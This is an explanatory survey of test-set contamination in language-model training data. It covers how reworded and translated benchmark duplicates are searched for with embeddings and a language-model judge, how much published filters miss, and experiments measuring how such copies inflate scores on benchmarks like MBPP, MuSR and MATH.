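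The longest run of words the two questions share is "What is the sum of the ages of", which is eight words long, so a 10-gram or 13-gram check finds nothing. An 8-gram check finds this phrase, but many unrelated questions about ages probably contain it too. A rule that removes any question with a match would remove all of them, while a score like decon's would probably be too low to remove even the question about Diane. Ignoring digits doesn't help either, because the names and sentence order still differ.

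This pair also shows a limit of the comparison with time series. A competitor who finds a rescaled copy of a series needs only two constants to turn it into a forecast. The answers to the questions about Diane and Emil are 47 and 50, but nobody can convert 47 into 50 without solving the problem.

What the two questions share is a method. If a person is a years old now and will be b at the later birthday, the father (or Alex) will then be 2b and the brother (or Allison) b ÷ 2. Both are b − a years younger today, so the sum of their ages is

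2b + b ÷ 2 − 2(b − a) = 2a + b ÷ 2

This gives 32 + 15 = 47 for Diane and 38 + 12 = 50 for Emil. A model that has memorised only the number 47 can't use it to answer the question about Emil, but one that has learned the steps can answer that question and any other of this type.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as contamination or legitimate practice. Yang and colleagues leave this open, but worry that models trained on such pairs memorise a solution pattern and fail on problems that don't fit it. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, the question about Diane is a semantic duplicate of the one about Emil, because learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

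Translation and renaming don't raise this difficulty, because they leave the answer unchanged. Anyone who has the answer to a translated copy of Janet's question also has the answer to the original, and doesn't need the two constants required to recover a rescaled series. A definition of contamination based on how much the wording has changed would treat a translation as more distant from the original than a question with the same wording and different numbers, even though the translation reveals more.

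## Searching training data by meaning instead of wording

A check for shared wording finds no match between the two versions of the question about Janet's ducks, although anyone who reads both can see that they are the same problem. But nobody can read every pair of texts. A benchmark of 164 tasks and a training set of 500,000 texts already make 82 million pairs. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage search, in which a comparison that takes little compute picks a few candidates for each test question and a language model then checks only those.

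### How the two stages work

The first stage uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Developers train such models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of how close two lists x and y are is their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

Cosine similarity is the Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. The first stage therefore resembles a correlation search in time series, except that the numbers come from a model and depend on what it has learned to treat as similar.

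The whole search has four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of every training text and every test question.
2. For each test question, find the k training texts with the highest similarity.
3. Give each pair to a language model, the judge, and ask whether the training text is a version of the test question.
4. Record the pairs for which the judge answers yes.

With k = 1, checking the benchmark's 164 tasks takes 164 judgments instead of 82 million, but the judge never sees a copy that the first stage ranked too low. Ingel and colleagues had searched the M4 data in much the same way, using correlation in the first stage and inspecting the results by hand in the second.

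### Why a similarity cutoff is not enough

Yang and colleagues found that no single similarity cutoff can replace the judge in deciding which pairs are copies, even within one benchmark. Different questions about abstract algebra in MMLU are so similar to one another that a cutoff of 0.4 produces many false matches. A cutoff of 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded questions about sociology.

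The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* shows how many false matches a cutoff can produce. Its developers, at Cisco, searched Tülu 3, a public dataset for finetuning chat models, for questions from several benchmarks. They give their similarity cutoff as 0.75 in one place and 0.8 in another. The table shows the share of each benchmark's questions with a match:

| Benchmark | Shared 8-grams | Similarity above the cutoff | Confirmed by the judge |
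|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.15% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.30% | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.75% | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| CyberMetric-500 (computer security) | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |

For GSM8K, the judge rejected about 95% of the questions that the cutoff had flagged. One typical false match pairs a question about the security risk of comparing two strings with "==" and a question about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. Both questions are about "==", but the answer to one doesn't answer the other.

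The two-stage search also missed some real copies. Another dataset, Open-Platypus, openly includes questions from MATH. The developers found exact copies of 97.8% of the benchmark's questions in it, but the judge confirmed only 91.0%. This may be because the similarity search was meant to skip pairs scoring above 0.95 and leave them to exact matching.

The 0% result for shared 8-grams in HumanEval may reflect earlier filtering. One of Tülu 3's sources has "heval_decontaminated" in its name, so someone had apparently already removed copies of HumanEval from it. The same check might have found many matches in the unfiltered data.

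### The 2023 comparison of detectors

Yang and colleagues tested several detectors on sets of 200 pairs. In each set, 100 pairs consisted of a test question and a reworded or translated version of it, and the other 100 were random pairs of questions. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines missed copies and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

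A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on these sets. The two similarity columns use different embedding models, the second of which was trained on many languages:

| Altered questions | 10-grams | Similarity, standard model | Similarity, multilingual model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded | 0 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0 | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
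| Sociology, reworded | 0 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, reworded | 0 | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| HumanEval, reworded in Python | 0 | 0.938 | Not tested | 0.995 |
| HumanEval, in C | 0 | 0.774 | Not tested | 0.974 |
| HumanEval, in JavaScript | 0 | 0.788 | Not tested | 0.980 |

The zeros for 10-grams are expected, because the researchers designed the altered questions to escape such checks. The standard embedding model missed nearly all the Chinese translations, while the multilingual one detected them. Strangely, the multilingual model detected the Chinese versions of the history questions but hardly any of the English rewordings.

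The judge was the only detector without false alarms on the MMLU questions, so its lowest F1, 0.940, means it missed about 11 of the 100 reworded sociology questions. The 10-gram check had an F1 of 0.816 on unaltered history questions. If it found all 100 exact copies, it must also have wrongly flagged about 45 of the 100 random pairs.

This test was easier for the judge than a real search. Two random history questions are usually about different events, whereas the first stage of a search returns the training texts that the judge is most likely to mistake for copies. Half of the test pairs were copies, but copies are rare in a large training set, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false matches than real ones.

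### Copies in public training sets

Yang and colleagues then ran the two-stage search on public data with GPT-4 as the judge. In samples of three pretraining sets, they found versions of 8.5% to 18.9% of HumanEval's 164 tasks:

| Training data | Benchmark | Test items with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
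| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| FLAN (part with worked reasoning) | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |

The full pretraining sets are much larger than the samples and may contain versions of more tasks. CodeAlpaca, by contrast, consists of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. A model that has learned HumanEval's tasks can reproduce them when someone asks it for exercises, so the tasks could have entered CodeAlpaca without anyone copying them.

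The researchers call all these matches "rephrased", but several of their own examples are almost word for word. A file in The Stack contains a complete HumanEval task, including its six examples and solution, with only two comment lines added. MathInstruct repeats a long MATH question about the volume of a cone and adds "Let's write a Python program to solve it." A 13-gram check would find both. The audit therefore measures how much of each benchmark is in the data in any form, not how much a verbatim-overlap check would miss.

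Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched training data for the solutions to programming tasks instead of the questions. They first compared each benchmark solution with every stretch of training code of the same length, counting how many characters must change to turn one into the other. They then took the 500 closest programs for each solution and compared their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its variable names, with the solution's. Each program's final score was the higher of the two similarities, on a scale from 0 to 100.

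Counting only scores of 100, they found these shares of the benchmarks' solutions:

| Benchmark | The Pile (GitHub part) | The Stack (Python part) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 tasks | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP, 500 tasks | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The 18.9% is 31 tasks, the same number that Yang and colleagues found in The Stack. This is probably a coincidence, because the two teams searched different samples and counted different things. The figure also depends heavily on the cutoff. If a score above 80 is enough, the share of HumanEval in The Stack rises to 63.4%.

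Riddell and colleagues point out that the creators of The Stack had already removed string matches with both benchmarks. The remaining programs were ones that the earlier filter had missed or that had never come from the benchmarks. Some of the perfect scores are also false. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list, and a program that counts the numbers that are zero or negative scored 100 because its structure is the same.

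### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest search so far. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers, unlike those of most strong models, publish the training data. They embedded a random 1% of the two pretraining collections, Dolma 3 and Dolmino, and the whole of the three datasets that turn the base model into a chat model. This came to about 260 GB of text in 350 million pieces, and the embedding took two days on eight H100 processors.

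They looked for versions of four benchmarks, and the results varied widely. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with logical solutions, the highest similarity was about 0.4, and they found no duplicates. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found few reworded copies but exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set. The exact copies were in one of the chat datasets, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error.

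For the other two benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (programming competition problems), they used a judge. For each problem, they took the 0.1% of texts in each of the five datasets that were most similar to it. From each dataset's share they selected either the top 100 or a random 100, so each method gave up to 500 candidates per problem.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash then sorted each pair into a category. Three categories counted as semantic duplicates: nearly identical problems, the same problem in other words, and a training problem more general than the test problem. A training problem that covers only part of the test problem did not count. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs Flash had accepted.

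Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their top candidates. Counting only the closest match, the figures fell to about 90% for MBPP and 28.4% for CodeForces. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

Some copies of a question come without a useful answer. One of the copied CodeForces problems involves text of up to 200,000 letters, and the solution in the training data tries every substring. There can be about 20 billion of them, far too many for a contest's time limit. The judge only checked whether the problems matched and didn't consider whether the attached solution worked.

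### How reliable the judge was

To test the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered identical or equivalent. Among the more general problems, it missed 30.4% from CodeForces and 16.5% from MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge missed real duplicates more often than it accepted false ones. That would follow if duplicates and non-duplicates were about equally common, but most candidates are not duplicates, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false duplicates. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, 500 unrelated candidates for a problem would produce about 22 false duplicates, and almost every problem would seem to have at least one.

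Other results for MBPP show that false alarms can't be the main explanation. About 40% of the randomly chosen candidates were duplicates, far more than 4.5%. The rate also rose steeply with similarity, from under 1% at similarities below about 0.35 to 60–85% at similarities above 0.8. A judge that made mostly random errors would not produce this pattern.

The CodeForces result is less secure. The search confirmed 1,150 pairs, about 0.5% of the 234,000 possible candidates. The hand-labelled sample contained about 70 CodeForces pairs that were not duplicates, and the first judge wrongly accepted one of them. That sample is too small to show whether the judge's error rate is below 0.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on the second judge, which should have removed many of the false alarms, but the published error rates describe only the first.

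Spiesberger and colleagues also estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem, since 40% of the top 0.1% were duplicates. This seems too high for the whole collection. The MBPP test set they used has 257 problems, so about one text in ten would have to duplicate some MBPP problem, unless many texts match several problems. The estimate is more plausible for the chat datasets, which contain many programming exercises.

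### How many of the copies published filters remove

The researchers then applied the filters that developers have described, along with some standard alternatives, to the pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs that each method would have removed:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4, 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
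| GPT-3, 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash (estimated word overlap) with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | Not tested | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | Not tested | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. The methods caught different copies in CodeForces, so together they found 125 of the 1,150 pairs, compared with 75 for the best method alone. The embedding method did no better than the others on MBPP, which is further evidence that a similarity cutoff can't replace a judge.

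These figures could underestimate the filters. If the Olmo team had already removed the copies that are easy to find, only the difficult ones would be left for the test. *Olmo 3* describes which datasets the team filtered:

| Dataset | Share searched | Earlier filtering by the Olmo team | For MBPP? | For CodeForces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 1% | None described | No | No |
| Dolmino | 1% | The decon tool | Yes | Unclear |
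| Three chat datasets | 100% | 8-grams, with at least 50% overlap | Yes | Probably not |

The team filtered the data for its own evaluations, which include MBPP or MBPP+ (a version with extra tests), although the list for the chat models does not include CodeForces. Four of the five datasets had therefore already gone through a filter for MBPP, so running the Olmo 3 procedure on them again removed only 0.10% of the MBPP pairs, as expected. We can infer little from this about how many copies the procedure would catch in raw text.

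In the sources for Dolmino, the Olmo team found complete test or validation sets of some benchmarks, and it removed more than 60,000 training examples for the reading test DROP alone. Counting such copies would make the filters' removal rates much higher. However, the chat datasets were filtered for ZebraLogic, among other benchmarks, and still contained half of its test set word for word.

The CodeForces figures are a better guide to what wording checks catch in unfiltered data, because the Olmo team probably did not filter the chat datasets for that benchmark, though the creators of the source datasets may have done some filtering. The published removal rates combine all five datasets; separate rates for Dolma 3 would give a clearer answer.

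### What counts as a duplicate

The results also depend on a broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort the confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by how the two problems were related:

| Relation between the problems | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
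| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Leaving out the more general problems would change the CodeForces figures little. Almost two thirds of the pairs are different problems that need the same algorithm, so excluding those would matter far more. It is debatable whether they are duplicates. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the part of a string of zeros and ones where the zeros outnumber the ones by the most. The search matched it with the well-known exercise of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Someone who can solve the list exercise still has to realize that the same method works on the string if each zero counts as 1 and each one as −1.

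The judge's instructions were also looser than the definition of a semantic duplicate. In the final check, the judge had to decide only whether the training problem gives significant insight into "a major part" of the test problem, not whether learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A related exercise that provides one important step could pass.

A stricter count would include only the first four rows of the table, where both texts state the same problem. That leaves about 27% of the CodeForces pairs, or 312. These can cover at most 67% of the benchmark's 468 problems, compared with the reported 75.9%. The real share is probably much lower, because several pairs often involve the same problem. If the strict duplicates cluster as much as the other pairs, only about a fifth of the problems have any.

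The central finding, that wording checks miss most altered copies, still holds under the much narrower strict definition, though the checks catch a larger share. If all 125 CodeForces pairs they caught were strict duplicates, the combined methods would have removed 40% of the strict duplicates and the best single method 24%. For MBPP, the combined rate would be at most about 2%, although the earlier filtering affects that figure. The finding that most CodeForces problems have a duplicate may not hold under the strict definition.

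### Simple exercises and differences between audits

MBPP's 100% is less alarming than it seems because the exercises are simple, such as picking the even numbers from a list or calculating the volume of a sphere. Programmers have written such code countless times, and it would be in any large collection even if MBPP had never existed. One match for the sphere exercise is a single line of C that gives the wrong volume because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. A model can learn a lot from this material, but training on it is closer to ordinary practice than to seeing the test in advance.

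The simplicity also helps explain why Riddell and colleagues found only 20.8% of MBPP in The Stack. There are many ways to write a simple program, and they counted only programs with almost the same characters or structure as the benchmark's solution. A program with a different structure would often not be among the 500 candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues counted any text that sets the same task, even if its solution works differently, and they searched more data. The two figures are therefore compatible, and the difference isn't evidence that contamination grew fivefold in two years.

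Model developers' own audits from 2026 still match wording, so their results are not comparable with those of either study. *MeditronFO* reports that its filter removed 7 of 145,367 questions and answers based on medical guidelines. *Apertus 1.5* reports removing 1.27% of one set of chat examples and none of several others. These figures are shares of the training data, whereas a search by meaning gives the share of the benchmark that has a match. A few thousand duplicates among a million training texts are less than 1% of the training data, but they could cover a whole benchmark.

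Using a large judge to search every training text by meaning is still too expensive. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore trained smaller models to imitate the judge, and they recommend developing an open model of this kind as a filter. Their CodeForces version seems accurate. On a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, 97% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates according to the judge, and it found 84% of all the duplicates.

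But the realistic share of duplicates is far below a quarter. This model wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicates, or 0.8%. If only 0.5% of the candidates are duplicates, as in the CodeForces search, about 35% of the pairs it flags would be real duplicates, and a developer who used it as a filter would discard nearly two harmless texts for every duplicate.

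## How much transformed copies raise benchmark scores

Discarding two harmless texts for every duplicate makes sense only if the duplicates raise scores. Researchers test this by adding copies of test questions to a model's training data and comparing its scores with those of a model trained without them.

### Training on a whole reworded test set

Yang and colleagues did this in 2023 with the kind of reworded questions on which they had tested their detectors. They used Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and its programming version, CodeLlama. They finetuned the models, which means that they continued the training for a short time on a small set of examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

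| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded questions | After training on the original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 | 100 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 100 |
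| CodeLlama, 13 billion | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time.

The gain depended on how much of the original text remained. The MMLU results in the table are for copies in which both the question and the answer options were reworded. When the researchers left the options unchanged, the scores rose further, to 88.5 and 89.9. The difference was larger for Chinese translations, where the smaller model scored 74.3 when the options were changed and 91.1 when they were not, probably because it could recognise the text of the correct option. On HumanEval, translating the solutions from Python into C added only about 12 points, but copies in five programming languages together added 27 to 31.

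The models' exposure to the test questions was extreme. The MMLU training data contained a version of every test question and no other text, and the models went through it 16 times immediately before the test. In ordinary training, a few copies of some of the questions are scattered among billions or trillions of words. The researchers also held no questions out of the training data, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models had memorised answers or learned to solve such problems.

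### Seen and unseen questions

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks into halves, finetuned the chat version of Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on the original questions of both. If the model learns a method, its score should rise on both halves, but if it only remembers answers, its score should rise only on the half it has seen. Each benchmark also had a control, a different benchmark meant to test similar skills.

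The researchers made the altered copies in a different way for each benchmark:

- **MuSR:** This benchmark also contains other kinds of problems, but the researchers used only its 250 murder mysteries. Behind each mystery is a tree of facts that determines which of two suspects is guilty. A language model wrote a new story from the same tree, in some versions after the researchers had changed facts that don't affect the answer.
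- **ZebraLogic:** The researchers reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes.
- **MBPP:** Claude Opus 4.5 reworded each programming exercise five times and wrote five new solutions.

Claude Opus 4.5 also acted as a teacher by writing out step-by-step reasoning for Olmo 3 to imitate. The table gives a selection of the results, again in percent:

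| Benchmark | Finetuning data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | New story, same facts | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MuSR | New story, several facts changed | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | 66.0 | – | 68.6 | 28.3 → 25.1 |
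| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded, new solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | 46.4 | – | 48.8 | 55.3 → 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, shuffled, new categories | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 → 50.4 |
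| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, not duplicates | 36.9 | – | 22.9 | Not tested |

On MuSR, every kind of copy added about 20 points to both halves, the mysteries with copies in the training data and those without, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. Olmo 3 probably learned how its teacher works through a mystery, since its score varied with the teacher. It reached 86% to 87% after three passes through reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries itself, but only 81% to 83% with GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%.

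Training on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topic similarity does not explain the gains. But this comparison is weak for MuSR, because even the closest texts in Olmo 3's training data were nothing like the mysteries. A better comparison would train the model on new mysteries that are not copies of any test question. The researchers used the program that makes such mysteries to generate 250 for testing, but they report no training on them. If training on new mysteries also added 20 points, the gain would not depend on the training examples being copies.

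Exact copies raised MBPP scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. The reworded exercises raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half, 7.2 on the unseen half and almost 12 on HumanEval, the control. Judging by the published standard errors, the 7.2-point gain could be due to chance, but the HumanEval gain probably is not. The new solutions also had a comment above every line of code, so they may have been better teaching material than the originals.

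The ZebraLogic score improved clearly only with exact copies. Copies that combined reworded puzzles, shuffled clues and replaced categories lowered the score by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers suggest that these puzzles and the teacher's reasoning had become too different from the test. Olmo 3 had also trained on exact copies of about half of this benchmark before the experiment, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

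Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score was 18% after the first stage of chat training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third, whose data contained the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the last rise. However, the score rose more than twice as much in the second stage, even though they found no copies in that stage's data, so ordinary training could also have caused the last 4.5-point rise.

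The researchers call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is thin. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, but guessing would score about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which training on logic puzzles would hardly help with. HumanEval is the only one of the three controls that is both similar to its benchmark and within the model's ability, and the model's score on it rose.

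### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic dose. They finetuned three base models, which had not yet had any chat training, on 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's chat data. In a second version, they replaced 500 of these with altered copies of MuSR questions, four for each of the 125 questions in the seen half. In a third version, the 500 were exact copies. These are the scores after ten passes through the data:

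| Model | Half | Before | No copies | Altered copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

On unseen questions, the models trained on altered copies scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained without copies. On seen questions, they scored 13 to 17 points higher. The extra gain on seen questions is a rough estimate of how much a model benefits from having trained on a version of the test question itself. It is only 3 to 6 points for altered copies, which could be chance with 125 questions in each half, but 23 to 32 points for exact copies. Altered copies therefore seem to help mostly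 by giving the model practice on murder mysteries, whereas exact copies help mostly because the model memorises the answers.

It is doubtful that the dose was realistic. The researchers took the rate of four duplicates in 10,000 texts from MBPP, and that estimate already seems too high for Olmo 3's training data as a whole. They applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates. They therefore estimated what would happen if duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries were as common in training data as duplicates of MBPP's simple Python exercises.

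All 125 seen questions had copies, so the copies made up 5% of the data. None of the copies were of unseen questions, so for the unseen half this share probably matters more than the number of copies per question. A general chat dataset may well contain 5% programming exercises, but it is unlikely to contain 5% long murder mysteries with two suspects.

The models also went through the data ten times, so they trained on versions of each seen question 40 times in total. After five passes, Olmo 3 trained with copies scored no higher on the unseen half than the model trained without them (56.5 against 57.4). Its later lead came partly from the model without copies getting worse, falling from 57.4 to 51.0. The final lead is 11 points, but 5 if measured against the earlier 57.4. The two Qwen models already had a clear lead after five passes.

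Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and Olmo 3 started at that level. A model that starts there may gain a lot from learning what the task requires. Olmo 3 also scored close to guessing on TrueDetective, so those results can't show whether it learned anything more general. Qwen3 improved slightly on TrueDetective. The published significance tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so a second run could turn out differently.

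### Exact copies in pretraining

Finetuning comes at the end of training, when a model has little time left to forget. But many copies enter during pretraining, the much longer first stage, when the model learns from web pages and books. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted exact copies of questions from seven benchmarks at random places in the training data. They left out 10,000 questions for comparison.

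The amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the DeepMind model whose developers found it to be the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by how many copies of a question the training data contained:

| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
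| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the two largest models' scores by 15 points or more. Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy could add as much as 3 points to the score of the 774-million-parameter model, although one copy of 10,000 questions would be about 0.003% of its training data.

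Copies raise scores less when a model trains on more data. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when the training data was twice the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, but made no measurable difference at 15 times the recommended amount. To find out why, the researchers inserted copies only early in training and then continued with new text. After five times the recommended amount of new text, even questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage.

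They repeated the test on a larger model by inserting four copies of each question into the training data of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Its scores on four benchmarks rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. Copies that appear early in training may therefore matter little in many recent models, which train on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Llama 3 70B, for example, trained on more than ten times the recommended amount.

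But how much a model forgets depends on the text it trains on afterwards. When the researchers trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new text, part of the advantage remained. Questions whose copies were spread evenly over the training also gained more than those whose copies came mostly at the end. Copies from the web are likely to be spread out. The chat datasets in which Spiesberger and colleagues found so many duplicates come last in training, so little new text follows to cause forgetting.

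Increasing model size has the opposite effect, making copies raise scores more. With 7 billion tokens of training data, four copies added 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. OLMo-7B also needed about six times as much new text to forget copies as a version of OLMo with a sixth of the parameters. Data per parameter is therefore a better guide to forgetting than the amount of data alone.

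### Questions that need a written solution

The seven benchmarks in that study are multiple-choice or similar tests, in which a model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than a few alternatives. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used MATH, which requires a model to write out a solution. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of the whole test set.

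Up to ten copies hardly affected the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies come to about 140 million, or 2% of the training data for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest. This is far more than in Bordt and colleagues' experiments.

Copies affected the models' predictions long before they raised the scores. With a single copy, almost all the models assigned the correct solutions a higher probability than the researchers estimated a model without copies ever would, however much computing power went into its training. The exact limit means little, because the estimate extends a curve through a few very small models to infinite compute. But the result does show that a copy can measurably change a model's predictions without adding any correct answers.

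Scores from memorised solutions also depended on how the models chose each token. In most of these tests, they always chose the most probable one. When they instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell to as little as a fortieth of their previous level. Small chances of error add up over a long solution. A model with a 99% chance of picking each token correctly has only a 13% chance of reproducing 200 tokens in a row.

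The researchers then tested the models on two sets of altered questions, one with different wording but the same numbers, and one with the same wording but different numbers. Even models trained on 316 copies of the originals scored practically zero on both sets, the same as models trained without copies.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the large gains from reworded questions in Llama 2. Yang and colleagues trained on altered questions and tested on the originals, while Schaeffer and colleagues did the reverse. Their model also had only 344 million parameters and couldn't solve any MATH problems, so it had little ability to recognise a reworded one, whereas Llama 2 could already solve some GSM8K problems. Schaeffer and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently.

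Further training could raise or lower the scores. Finetuning on MATH's official training questions helped models with fewer than ten copies of the test set in their pretraining data. With more than ten copies, it made the correct test solutions less probable. In most cases these models got better at new problems, but forgetting memorised solutions outweighed that improvement.

### How much an altered copy counts

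In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorising the original. They put altered copies into the training data, which neither pretraining study did. They generated passages of 100 tokens, continued training four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on data that contained some of these passages, and tested how reliably they could tell from a model's predictions which passages had been in the data. More exact copies make this easier, so they could work out how many exact copies would have had the same effect as a set of altered ones.

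If ten altered copies have the same effect as two exact copies, each counts as 0.2 of a copy. These are some of the results for GPT-Neo, one of the four models:

| Change to the passage | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced by plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced by random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 of 100 tokens replaced by random ones | 0.43 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced by plausible ones | 0.19 |
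| An extra token inserted between every two tokens | 0.21 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Reworded by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Reworded by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A 13-gram check would almost never find a copy with half of its tokens replaced at random places. Of the passage's 88 runs of 13 tokens, an average of only about 0.004 runs would remain intact. Yet five or six such copies would have as much effect as one exact copy. If an extra token is inserted between every two tokens, the copy and the original share no run of even two tokens, but the copy still has a fifth of the effect of an exact one.

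A passage with 15 random tokens, which may no longer make sense, contributed more to memorisation than any of the reworded versions. Of the reworded versions, those that kept more of the original word sequences contributed more. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models memorise mainly the words and only to a small extent the meaning.

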